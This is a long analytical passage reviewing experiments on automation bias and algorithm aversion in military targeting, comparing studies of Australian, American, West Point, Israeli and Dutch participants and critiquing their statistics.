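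Many cadets said the labels did affect them. When the labels were correct, 29.1% of answers after clear clips described a positive effect and 19.1% a negative one, and after blurred clips these shares rose to 37.7% and 24.5%. When the labels in blurred clips were incorrect, 45.2% of answers described a negative effect and 22.1% a positive one. These answers do not contradict the regression, because a label may distract or reassure a cadet without changing his decision, but they make it less likely that cadets simply ignored the labels.

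Dobos and colleagues say their finding challenges both optimists, who expect AI labels to reduce mistakes, and pessimists, who expect soldiers to defer to the labels. They limit the finding to simple scenes that people can see for themselves. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the project also aimed to test concerns about "ethical deskilling", in which soldiers come to depend on a system and gradually lose the ability to make complex ethical judgements. An experiment with twelve short clips can't measure a gradual loss, so that question remains open.

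### Americans and a robot that guessed

Participants in the American experiments had much less information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), they played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick meant that enemies were there, and a tilde (~) meant civilian allies. One of the eight photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

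The participant chose enemy or ally and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own opinion, agreeing with the participant half the time regardless of who was right. The participant chose and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether their choices were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

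In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or shown as a life-sized projection. They reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% of the cases where the robot agreed. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often they reversed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time.

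The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, had similar results. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These falls in accuracy are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose people had reversed their answers at the same rates but without any sense of which ones were wrong. In the first experiment, they would have kept 41.7% of the right answers and corrected 58.3% of the wrong ones, for a final accuracy of:

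0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 46%

They actually scored 53.8%, so they were somewhat selective about which answers they reversed. If their first answers were as accurate before disagreements as overall, they must have reversed about 53% of the right ones and 72% of the wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues also found in their own analysis that people were more likely to reverse wrong answers.

For the second experiment, the same calculation gives 45%, higher than the reported 41.3%. To do this badly, people would have had to reverse their right answers more often than their wrong ones, about 70% to 62%. But in the paper's regressions for both experiments, people reversed wrong answers more often. Either the robot happened to disagree mostly when people had answered correctly, or one of the figures is wrong. The data are public, so another researcher could check. The reversal rate, which is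 the more important result, does not depend on this discrepancy.

The fall of about 20 points also applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, which were half the total. Across all trials in the first experiment, the robot's advice lowered accuracy from 72% to about 63%.

In hindsight, participants trusted the robot too much, because it was no more accurate than a coin toss. But they had no way of knowing how accurate it was. Suppose a participant who is right 72% of the time thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the robot has about a 61% chance of being right, so it makes sense to switch. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have noticed the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but this would have been very difficult. A robot with 80% accuracy would disagree with this participant in four or five of 12 trials,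 and the random robot disagreed in six. A participant who felt they were guessing should expect any robot, however accurate, to disagree with them about half the time.

The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people deferred to AI in particular or would have deferred to anyone who sounded competent. They had no control group that answered twice without advice, either. Some people who are unsure of a memory will change their answer simply because they are asked again, and a control group would have shown how many.

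Participants were more willing to change their minds after identifying enemies than after identifying allies, so the robot could talk them out of a strike more easily than into one. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

### Why the results differ

The two teams measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people reversed their decisions after the AI disagreed with them, while the Australian team counted correct decisions in all the clips, including those where the label only confirmed what a cadet could already see. The results can be compared by how much more often people end up right when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In the first American experiment, this works out to about 91% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, a gap of 57 points. For the Australian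 cadets, the figures were 78.6% and 75.9% in the clear clips, and 69.4% and 72.2% in the blurred ones.

Chance doesn't explain the conflict between the American and Australian results either. The American gap is about 3.0 on the scale of the Australian model. The confidence interval for the clear cabin clips has an upper limit of 0.85, and that limit isn't much above 2 in any of the four models. The Australian experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of labels, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the American gap.

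Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets may have discounted the labels because they were told in the briefing that the labels could be wrong. That warning may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the American robot also introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. The robot's manner does not explain the difference well either. Unlike the labels, the robot spoke, made faces and thanked people for changing their minds. But in the second American experiment, one group got its advice from a machine that showed its answers in a text box and did not react to the participants' answers. That group still reversed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the group advised by the humanoid.

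The most obvious remaining difference is whether people could check the advice. The cadets could see the person and the label beside him until they shot or the clip ended. The Americans saw a symbol for less than a second and had only their memory of it when they made their first choice.

People who can check a machine's output can also discover that it is unreliable. If the three label conditions were equally common, half of the labels the cadets saw were wrong, so the imitation AI was as useless as the American robot. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake, whereas the Americans never found out who had been right. Some of the cadets' indifference to the labels may therefore have been justified by the system's unreliability, and they might have paid more attention to labels that were right 95% of the time.

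The timing of the advice probably matters less, though neither team tested it. The Americans committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, which should, if anything, have made them harder to sway than the cadets, who saw the labels on the screen as they decided. But asking people the same question again right after the robot disagrees with them may hint that they got it wrong.

There is better evidence that people changed their answers because they were unsure. The Americans' confidence in their first answers averaged 55 in one experiment and 56 in the other. When the robot disagreed, initial confidence averaged 49 or 50, depending on the experiment, among those who changed their answers, and 66 or 67 among those who kept them. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so this is a correlation, but the pattern was nearly identical in two quite different groups.

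The cadets were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong. They made more mistakes in the blurred clips than in the clear ones, but were more confident. In the blurred cabin clips they were right less often than the American students, who scored 72% from memory, but they did not feel that they needed help. So people do not seem to rely on AI for a difficult task unless they notice that they are finding it difficult. The comparison is rough, because the cadets said only whether they agreed that their decision was right, and they said so after shooting or holding fire, when people tend to justify what they have done.

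The participants also differed. The cadets were mostly men with at least a year of military training, and most had played shooting games. Of the American students, 78.5% were women, and the American online participants were 42 years old on average. Cadets may have learned to trust their own eyes, or may have wanted to show that they could do the job without help. But the two American groups behaved similarly despite large differences in age and sex, which suggests that the task affected behavior more than the participants' backgrounds did.

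Advice may also sway cadets. In *Robots in the Moral Loop*, a field study by researchers including some at the US Air Force Academy, about half of the cadets moved towards the option with the better overall outcome after being advised to choose it, whether the adviser was a robot or a human. Most of those cadets changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The choices were moral dilemmas, so the cadets had no picture to check the advice against. The results fit the idea that people follow advice they cannot check, even if they have military training.

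The best explanation is probably that the cadets could see the evidence and felt sure of what they saw, while the Americans could neither see the evidence nor feel sure. The two experiments cannot show whether seeing the evidence or feeling sure mattered more, because they always occurred together.

### Who trusts a robot's threat assessment

Individuals differ widely from averages like these. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, studied these differences in 118 American students who played soldiers travelling through a simulated town ahead of a convoy. A robot partner sent a text message at each of 24 stops, saying whether the area was safe or threatening and why. The students then rated how confident they were in its assessment and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation. Nobody had to shoot or give an order, so the study measured trust rather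 than reliance.

The visible scene strongly affected students' trust in the robot. Some streets had broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people, while others were clean and calm. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged about 4 when the robot's assessment matched what students could see and about 2.5 when it did not. Like the cadets, these students could see the evidence and judged the machine by it. However, the sharpest contrasts are weakly supported, because the robot classified only one of the eight most dangerous scenes as safe and only one of the eight calmest scenes as threatening. Something peculiar to those two scenes could have lowered the ratings.

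The researchers also varied the robot's reasons. For half of the students, it referred to physical evidence such as chemicals or the outline of a weapon. For the other half, it claimed to read people's emotions and intentions from signs such as their breathing, posture and speech. Average trust was about the same in both groups, but what predicted it was different. Before the task, students had filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to robots. The correlation between their trust during the task and their general intention to rely on a robot partner was 0.44 when the robot judged psychology and 0.07 when it judged physical evidence. For confidence in robots' psychological judgements, the two correlations were 0.42 and −0.10. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

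If a robot reports that it has detected explosives, a student's general opinion of robots may have little effect on whether the student believes it. If it reports that a man in the street is planning violence, students who like robots tend to believe it and those who don't tend not to. This could matter for weapons because the Australian cadets' order depended on hostile intent, which is a psychological judgement. An AI that labelled intent instead of objects might divide soldiers more than the labels in that experiment did.

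These correlations are tentative. Each group had only 59 students, so a correlation of 0.44 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the researchers tested dozens of correlations. They had expected attitudes to robots that read physical evidence to matter mainly in the group given physical reasons, but found the opposite. Not every attitude followed the pattern, since students who disliked interacting with robots trusted this one less whichever reasons it gave.

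In the American drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to give in to it. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed its advice. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using questionnaires to measure attitudes beforehand. They suggest that armies could use such questionnaires to select operators or adapt their training. Selecting operators on this basis would be premature, because nobody in the study relied on the robot.

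### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A single experiment could test the main explanations for why the cadets and the Americans behaved so differently. Everyone would see the same film clips and get advice from the same AI, which would be right 80% of the time, the figure that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest for future work. The researcher would randomly vary two things between participants:

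- **Visibility:** the person with the rifle or camera stays on the screen until the participant decides, or disappears after a second.
- **Timing:** the label is on the screen from the start, or appears only after the participant has made a first choice.

If visibility is the explanation, people should follow the AI's mistakes much more often when the picture disappears, whenever the advice comes.

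Uncertainty is harder to vary, because blurring the picture made the cadets less accurate without making them less sure of themselves. The researcher could instead tell a randomly chosen half of the participants their scores from a practice round. A cadet who learns that he shot seven out of ten people with cameras would probably become less confident, although the film would look the same to him. If he then began to follow the AI's labels, the researcher would know that doubt was enough to make him do so, even when he could still see the evidence. The practice round should contain no labels, so that he learns nothing about the AI from his score.

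Researchers can't randomly assign people to be cadets, so they would have to recruit cadets and civilians and test both groups in every condition. If training or character explains the conflicting results, cadets should follow the AI less than civilians do even when the picture disappears. For a few clips, the researchers could ask for a second decision without giving any advice, to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

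The experiment would not need to be very large. The gap between right and wrong advice was 57 points for the American students and about 3 for the cadets who saw clear clips. If this gap varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 20 people per group would be enough to detect a factor that accounts for half the difference between the students and the cadets. Testing for an interaction between the factors would take several times as many people.

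The same clips could also test how people supervise an autonomous weapon, if the weapon fired at whatever it had labelled hostile unless the participant stopped it. The robot persuaded the Americans to call off a strike more easily than to launch one, but in this version a participant who did nothing because of doubt would let the weapon fire.

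## Experiments on accepting advice about targets

Before anyone fires, someone has to identify the target and decide whether to approve a strike. The experiments on how people take advice about these decisions were much larger than those on shooting. Unlike the American experiments with the guessing robot, they included some advice from human analysts, so the results can show whether people treat AI differently from a person. In every experiment, the AI was again a decision-support system.

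### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more:

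1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to choose "friendly" or "enemy".
2. An algorithm or a human analyst, introduced as a member of the team, gave its own identification.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The last five aircraft were harder to identify than the first five. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its identification was right. In rounds without advice, participants could not change their answer, so the experiment does not show how often people change their minds unprompted.

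Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right only half the time, so it must have disagreed with them about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Americans advised by the guessing robot switched in 58–67% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They scored each participant from 0 to 1 on knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (such as having read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications) combined. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time when an algorithm gave the advice. The rate rose to a peak of 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% at the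 top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The rise is better supported than the fall. In the published model, a score of x adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the total that the model converts into a probability. This amount is highest when x is about 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23, so most participants were on the rising part of the curve. (Without the model's adjustments, the rate peaked near the average score.) The predicted rate falls to 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the predicted rate is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

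The rate of switching also counts both corrections after good advice and mistakes after bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring judgement in a supplementary analysis of people who did badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes after an algorithm's advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. But the researchers could not assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who have it may also be more attentive or better educated.

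Most participants had little reason to stick to their first answer. They identified an average of 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is guessing should follow any adviser that does better than chance, and participants might reasonably have expected an extensively tested algorithm to do so. Those who did well in practice changed their answers less often. People with a perfect score did so after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

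People followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still being tested. Describing an algorithm as well tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory course on international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 (44.6%) completed the task for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

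| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong advice from an algorithm followed, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Degree in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Women | 57% | 28% |

The main result is how often participants followed wrong advice. These rates come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, and they cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the public's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times.

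Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 9.0% and 3.9% for the same mistakes. These are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including rounds in which the algorithm was right. They also give lower switching rates in the paper's text, 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, but don't explain how these fit with the 23% and 14% in the tables. Cadets switched a little over half as often as the public in both sets of figures.

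By the lower count, the cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still being tested. The public's rates were nearly equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it could not have improved their accuracy, because the researchers had made both the well-tested advisers and those still being tested right half the time.

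The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1% of the public's easier rounds and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. The public had 1,592 easier rounds with an algorithm, which should have been right in about 796 of them. The researchers counted 718 cases of aversion in these rounds, which would mean that people rejected right advice 90% of the time. But right advice contradicts only people who first answered wrongly, and the public cannot have been wrong in nine rounds out of ten. The 718 cases must include people who answered correctly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept their answer.

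Subtracting 718 from 796 leaves about 78 rounds in which right advice led members of the public to correct a mistake, compared with 143 in which wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer. For the cadets, the same subtraction gives about 29 corrections and 20 abandoned right answers, so they may have been much better at telling good advice from bad. They probably also had fewer mistakes to correct, so they may have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed, which would make them less averse to the algorithm than the public. These estimates are rough, especially for the cadets, because they assume exactly half of the advice was right.

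### Whether military education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove why the cadets did better, but suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI. But it also selects its cadets, and people were not randomly assigned to West Point or the comparison group.

The cadets' skill at recognising aircraft is a strong rival explanation. People who know they have seen an enemy wing tip have good reason to ignore an algorithm that disagrees. The researchers tried to adjust for skill using the practice scores, but five practice aircraft are too few to measure it well. If every member of the public had been equally skilled, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so luck probably caused most of the variation, and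 adjusting for the scores would leave much of the difference in skill unaccounted for.

Skill also affects the measure of bias in two opposite ways. Skilled participants may resist wrong advice more often, but they have more chances to be misled, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. These effects may have cancelled out in the model, which would explain why practice scores did not predict bias. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'. The real gap between the groups may therefore be wider than the published one, but these estimates do not show what caused it.

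The cadets may also have made more effort than the public, because they were answering a request from their course director rather than a survey company's questionnaire. Someone who clicked at random both times would choose the right answer at first in half of the rounds and then change it in half of those, so they would appear to follow wrong advice in 25% of rounds. A minority of careless respondents could therefore account for some of the public's apparent automation bias.

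The groups also differed in nationality and timing. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. The public took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That is true of the participants' first answer, but their decision to follow an algorithm could easily depend on whether they had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

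If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people with more background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often within each group, but they did not do so detectably. The statistical model allowed only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the nine-country experiment. Even so, the result does not support the idea that teaching cadets about AI protected them.

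Researchers could test the effect of education much better by comparing cadets with new arrivals, who have passed the same selection but not yet had the training. Better still, West Point could randomly assign cadets to take an AI course this term or next, and give everyone the aircraft task between the two terms. Kahn and colleagues also recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services, since these groups may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties.

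### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged strikes. They published the results as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it is unclear who is responsible for its errors.

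Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes using information from either an AI or human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He doesn't give the size of this difference. In the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers describe the evidence for algorithm aversion as strong, but strong evidence of a difference does not mean that the difference is large. For example, if an experiment had 1,000 participants, half of them advised by AI, who each made one decision and approved about half of the strikes overall, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of only 9 percentage points.

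In the second experiment, participants received more detailed information, which a reader commenting on Schneier's post described as three points of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap between AI and human analysts, but the claim in the abstract is only that explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The abstract's wording is safer, because crediting the detail with removing the gap would require evidence that the gap was reliably smaller than in the other experiment and that the two sets of participants were otherwise alike.

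A gap in approval rates can also close in two ways, with opposite consequences for people near the target. If participants approved 70% of the strikes recommended by humans and 60% of those recommended by AI, extra detail might raise the AI figure to 70% or lower the human figure to 60%. An army that knew only that the gap had closed could not tell whether explanations would lead to more strikes or fewer.

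Shereshevsky reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Their comparison shows that people did not defer to AI more than to human analysts, but not whether they deferred too much to both. If officers approved 95% of the strikes recommended by humans and 90% of those recommended by AI, they would count as averse to AI even though they rejected few of either.

This distinction matters for the dispute over Israel's use of AI in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they spent only seconds checking people picked out by a system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify their accounts, and Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. The Israeli military says AI tools produce more targets faster,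 "but not at the expense of accuracy" (Fortune, 2025). The experiment makes it less likely that personnel trust an AI simply because it is an AI, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked targets during the war.

### Why the Israeli results differ

| | Nine countries | West Point | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify an aircraft, then keep or change the answer | The same | Approve or reject a simulated strike |
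| Participants | 9,000 adults | 236 cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | 2,015 military personnel |
| Main measure | How often people changed their answer | How often people followed an algorithm's wrong advice | How willing people were to approve strikes recommended by AI or by humans |
| Main result | Reliance on AI rose with background in AI, then fell | Cadets followed wrong advice less often | People were less willing to approve strikes recommended by AI |

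The West Point cadets hardly cared whether advice came from an algorithm or a human, but the Israelis did. One possible reason is that the cadets had seen the aircraft. They could compare the advice with what they remembered of the wings and tail, so it mattered less who gave it. Someone approving a strike from a report may have little to judge it by except the reputation of its source. The effect of adding source data fits this explanation, because the data gave participants something to judge besides who gave the advice. The explanation also fits the experiments on shooting, in which Australian cadets who could see the scene were much less easily swayed than Americans who had to rely on memory.

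The stakes might also explain the difference. Misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody, even in the story, whereas the Israelis had to consider collateral damage. Shereshevsky points to earlier research in which people became more reluctant to rely on machines as the stakes rose. Or the Israelis may have trusted analysts because they knew some as colleagues. The task, the stakes and the participants all changed together, so these explanations are hard to separate. A researcher could start by telling a randomly chosen half of the cadets that the unidentified aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people on board.

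In all three experiments, ignoring the AI left things as they were, but an autonomous weapon can fire if its operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice, and did not measure whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning. The cadets' reluctance to change their answers protected them from bad advice, but it could make them slow to stop a weapon if it came partly from a habit of leaving things alone.

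### When rejecting the AI is a mistake

Approval rates alone cannot show whether participants in the Israeli experiment who trusted human analysts more than the AI were right that such systems make more mistakes.

Even the greater reluctance at high levels of collateral damage need not be a bias against machines. Suppose that hitting a real target is worth B, and that a strike does harm C to bystanders whether or not the target is real. If p is the probability that the target is real, the strike does more good than harm only if:

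p × B > C, or p > C/B

It is crude to put military advantage and civilian lives on one scale, but doing so shows how the pattern could arise. An officer might believe, for example, that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. When C is half of B, the officer needs to be more than 50% sure and approves strikes recommended by either source. When C is 85% of B, the officer needs to be more than 85% sure and approves only strikes recommended by humans. The officer has the same modest doubt about the AI in both cases, but that doubt changes the decision only when many civilians are at risk.

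The officer is making good decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time, but if it is right 95% of the time, the officer is rejecting strikes that would meet the officer's own standard. An officer who has never seen the system's record can only guess, and caution is reasonable when a wrong guess could kill people.

Fewer approved strikes are therefore not the same as better decisions. Suppose an AI recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are real and 10 are mistakes:

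| Officers' decisions | Real targets struck | Mistaken targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 80 without telling them apart | 72 | 8 |
| Approve 60 without telling them apart | 54 | 6 |
| Approve 60 after finding most of the mistakes | 59 | 1 |

Officers who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones hit the wrong target in one strike in ten, whether they approve 80 recommendations or 60. Officers who approve 60 after finding most of the mistakes hit the wrong target far less often, but a researcher who recorded only approvals could not tell the two groups apart when both approve 60. To do so, the researcher would have to decide in advance which recommendations were wrong and put evidence of the errors in the file for a careful officer to find.

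Rejecting a machine's output can also lead to an attack. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of the opposite error. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system, whose crews routinely relied on its automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. A general instruction to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews but made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

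The number of recommendations can matter more than the share that officers approve. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold for identifying targets could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Commanders may set that threshold for everyone, regardless of what individual officers think of the AI. Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets, even when they are lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and in the past armies could not find every target the law allowed them to attack. He gives the example of a human team that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human team's targets, they would authorise 80 strikes a year. If aversion to AI led them to approve only 40% of its targets, they would still authorise 7,300 a year.

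## How far laboratory results apply to combat

The West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the aircraft task and were in no danger. An experienced soldier who is in danger and has worked with a weapon for a year may behave differently. Some differences between the laboratory and combat would make experiments overstate how much soldiers rely on machines, and others would make them understate it.

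### Civilians, cadets and experienced soldiers

Soldiers are hard to recruit, so researchers often test students or online workers instead. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment on 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Participants watched about five minutes of first-person video of a search through two abandoned houses, with a small drone scouting ahead. On the first floor of each house, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle. On the second, it wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the participant came upon a thief or a smoking bomb that turned out to be a dud.

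The drone gave a certainty level ("70% certainty") in only one of the two houses. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to hear the drone apologise for its mistake and explain the cause. Participants rated their trust before the mistake, just after it, and after the drone's next piece of advice.

| Average trust (1 to 6) | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 4.45 | 4.19 |
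| Just after the mistake | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the next advice | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Drone that stated its certainty, all ratings | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Drone that did not, all ratings | 3.36 | 3.35 |

Soldiers and civilians lost and regained trust in much the same way, and both trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Civilians' trust also fell less after the mistake if the drone had stated its certainty, and it recovered more after an apology (by 0.80 points, against 0.34 without one). Neither of these two effects was statistically significant among soldiers. Some soldiers explained afterwards that people in the military readily say "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry".

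Kox and colleagues did not test soldiers and civilians against each other, which weakens the evidence that the two groups differ. The p-value for the smaller fall in trust with an apology was 0.04 among civilians and 0.09 among soldiers, a difference that could easily arise even if both groups responded identically. If the apology helped the soldiers a little, that difference from civilians could also be due to chance. The evidence would be more convincing if the apology had made soldiers trust the drone less. The soldiers were also all men and slightly older on average, while about half of the civilians were women.

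Civilians therefore seem a reasonable substitute for soldiers in studies of how trust falls after a machine's mistake, but engineers should test the wording of the machine's messages on soldiers. The experiment provides no evidence about how much people would rely on the machine, because participants only watched and gave ratings.

Civilian samples may overstate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI that helps people analyse data, in fields such as medicine and education. They compared the studies that had found automation bias with those that had not:

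| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake | 5 | 0 |
| Experts, on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, on tasks from their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The review reports that nine studies found bias, but its breakdown adds up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, whereas a doctor testing a tool for her own clinic has a reason to look closely.

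This count of findings doesn't compare how large the bias was. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than judgements about the present. Studies of experts are probably smaller too, which makes them more likely to miss a real effect. Still, the pattern agrees with the West Point result, in which cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. The pattern might not hold for soldiers trained to trust the machine.

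### Real deaths and personal danger

Nobody dies in an experiment, so participants may follow a machine more casually than they would in war. Research cited by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that soldiers grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. If so, laboratory results overstate how much soldiers would rely on AI when deciding whether to attack somebody else.

Danger to the soldier himself could instead make him more willing to fire. A soldier who thinks a wrong engagement is four times as bad as a missed one should hold fire unless he is more than 80% sure of the target. But if the target may be a missile heading for his own position, he might think the two mistakes are equally bad, and his threshold would fall to 50%. A participant who is safe in a laboratory may therefore seem more willing to ignore an alarm than a soldier under attack would be.

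An American crew faced this kind of decision in Kuwait in March 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado with a Patriot air-defence missile, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that automatically answers an electronic query, but the Tornado's did not, most likely because it had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

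Danger may also change what people perceive. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off and flew towards it. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

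*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of bias against a machine that was right. But the crew may have misread the altitude and speed that the ship's Aegis combat system gave them, rather than distrusted it. If so, teaching them to trust the system more might not have helped. Calm participants in a quiet laboratory will probably make fewer such mistakes than a crew in combat, so an experiment could make a display look safer than it is.

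### Long use and rare mistakes

Most participants in the experiments on shooting and identifying targets worked for less than an hour with a machine that was wrong about half the time. Soldiers may use a weapon for months without seeing it pick a wrong target.

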